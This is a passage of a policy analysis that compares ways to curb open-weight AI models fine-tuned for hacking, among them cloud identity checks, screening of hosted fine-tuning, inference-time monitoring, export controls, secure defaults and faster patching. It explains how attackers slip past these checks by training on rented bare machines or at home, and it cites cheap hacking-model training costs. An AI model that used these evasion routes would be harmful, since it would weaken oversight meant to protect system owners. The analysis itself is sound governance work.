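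Governments could require cloud companies to verify who rents their chips, much as banks verify who opens an account. *Beyond Training* points out that proposals for these "know your customer" checks suit large, identifiable customers who commit to long training runs. Post-training on the scale of GLM-5.3's, which may have occupied thousands of chips for weeks, fits that description, but PrivEsc-LLM's training took only four chips and about 13 hours.

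A company that rents out bare machines can see how hard the chips are working, but not what the customer is training unless it inspects the customer's data. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if criminal jobs were rare. Suppose a company hosts 10,000 small fine-tuning jobs a month and ten of them are for criminal hacking models. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. The company would have to look through the private data of about 11 innocent customers for each criminal it found.

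Identity checks could still help investigators after an attack if the customer's identity was genuine. The attackers in the autumn used stolen keys to access AI, so some would presumably use stolen identities as well.

Hosted fine-tuning is more promising because the company that does the training can read the examples its customers upload. Thousands of records of attacks on Linux machines would stand out even in a small training job. Security firms would upload similar records for legitimate reasons, so the company would also need to vet its customers. An attacker could avoid the check by renting a bare machine and training the model there, which takes more technical skill but not much more money.

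The attacker could also avoid cloud companies by training at home. The finished model took about 53 H100-hours to train. If a gaming card were a fifth as fast as an H100 and had enough memory, the same training would take about 11 days, and no company would see it.

### Monitoring models in use

Inference-time governance applies rules at inference, when a trained model is run. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways of doing this, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20, giving the same rating on five and differing by one step on the other two.

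That availability is weak evidence of how well the controls work against a determined opponent. None of the 20 is rated adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, but controls that a hosting company runs outside the model can survive. The ratings also cover only commercial providers, and the paper treats models run on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

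Controls on hosted models could have affected many of the autumn's attackers, who relied on those models. They also reduce privacy for other users, because a company that monitors each request learns far more about its customers than one that checks who is renting a thousand chips.

*The Closing Window* explains that restricting the use of large models is much harder than restricting their training, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. For a small specialist model, the added training is hardly easier to detect than the use, so a government gains little by intervening at the training stage.

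### Export controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The plausible ones are model weights before publication, access to hosted models, chips and training materials.

The United States tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department later announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered a small specialist model, because training one takes far less compute than the threshold.

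The legal basis for controlling access to hosted models is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's answer as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department might reply that a user can train another model on enough of those answers. That argument has some merit for building exploits, but much less for skills that an open-weight teacher model can demonstrate.

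Chip controls come too late for small models because millions of people already own gaming cards or computers that can run one. Puri estimates that ten Nvidia V100s, which are older data-centre chips, have more than enough power for any of the misuse campaigns in the RAND study and cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* expects controls on open models to be porous and to risk disrupting innovation. International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* favors more emphasis on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring, but these face the problem of the $121 job again. Export controls also don't stop a criminal in the country that imposes them. They would probably help most by delaying large laboratories that would otherwise publish a better teacher.

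### Making the targets harder to attack

Defences work whichever model an attacker uses and however the attacker trained it. The best evidence for them is the NCSC's finding that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. The finding is also a little discouraging, because organisations have known about those practices for years.

Secure defaults are settings that make a product safe before its owner changes anything. One weakness PrivEsc-LLM learned to exploit is a password left in a readable file. If installation software stopped leaving passwords in such files, spending $121 to train a model to find them would be pointless. Secure defaults also put the work on one vendor instead of thousands of customers, many of whom have no security staff.

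Removing some of the openings can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose an attempt costs $10, a success is worth $5,000 and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The attacker earns an average of $50 for every $10 spent. If better defaults remove nine-tenths of the openings, the average falls to $5 and the attacker loses money. Someone determined to break into a particular organisation may still search until they find one of the remaining openings.

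Detection also matters, because weak models depend on retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code in private, but would probably be deterred on a live system, where failures can attract attention.

Faster patching shortens the time in which an attacker can exploit a published fix. For software such as Firefox, the period of exposure is roughly:

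exposure = d + u − e

Here d is the time in days between the fix appearing in public code and the update reaching users, u is how long a user takes to install it, and e is how long an attacker needs to build an exploit. If d is 7, u is 2 and e is 2, the user is exposed for seven days. Releasing the update within a day of the fix reduces that to one day. But GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox exploit took 12 hours, and against an attacker that fast the user would still be exposed for two and a half days.

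Early access to strong models, as in Glasswing, was less helpful to open-source projects that had too few people to make fixes. Paying maintainers may help these projects more than access to a better model.

These defences have drawbacks. Updates sometimes break things, secure settings can be inconvenient, and hospitals and factories often depend on equipment that nobody updates any more. Even good defences don't stop every attack that uses an unknown flaw, although they can limit how far the attacker gets. Unlike controls on models, they remain useful when a better open-weight model comes out.

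### How the options compare

The scores below are for an individual who trains a small hacking model at home, starting from a downloaded model. For the defences in the last three rows, the first column shows whether they stop attacks, and the second shows how much they burden legitimate users.

| Option | Catches the dangerous models | Spares harmless ones | Costly to evade | Buys useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
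| Worst-case testing before release | Partly: future base models and teachers only | Yes, but testing is expensive for small developers | Partly: older models remain available | Yes, for building exploits |
| Fixed-budget trigger | Partly: depends on the testers' environments | Yes, if it tests a hard skill | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, if set with a wide margin |
| Filtering training data | Little effect on hacking | Poorly: programming would suffer | No: a harness can supply information | Little |
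| Resistance to fine-tuning | Not reliably so far | Unclear | No, with current methods | Little |
| Withholding generators, trajectories and specialists | Partly | Partly: research becomes harder to check | Weeks of skilled work | Some, for new skills |
| Checks by environment vendors | No | Yes | No | A little, against large laboratories |
| Checks by teacher providers | Only with closed teachers | Partly | Only with closed teachers | Some, for building exploits |
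| Identity checks on rented chips | No | Mostly | No | Little |
| Checks by hosted fine-tuning services | Yes, if the attacker uses one | Partly: security firms need vetting | No | Little |
| Inference-time monitoring | No | Partly: it reduces privacy | No | None once the model runs at home |
| Export controls | No | Partly | No | Some, by delaying better teachers |
| Faster patching | Yes, for known flaws | Mostly | Yes: the attacker needs another flaw | Yes |
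| Early access for defenders | Partly: someone must make the repairs | Yes | Partly | Yes, about four to seven months |
| Secure defaults | Yes, for common weaknesses | Mostly | Yes, unless the attacker wants one particular target | Yes |
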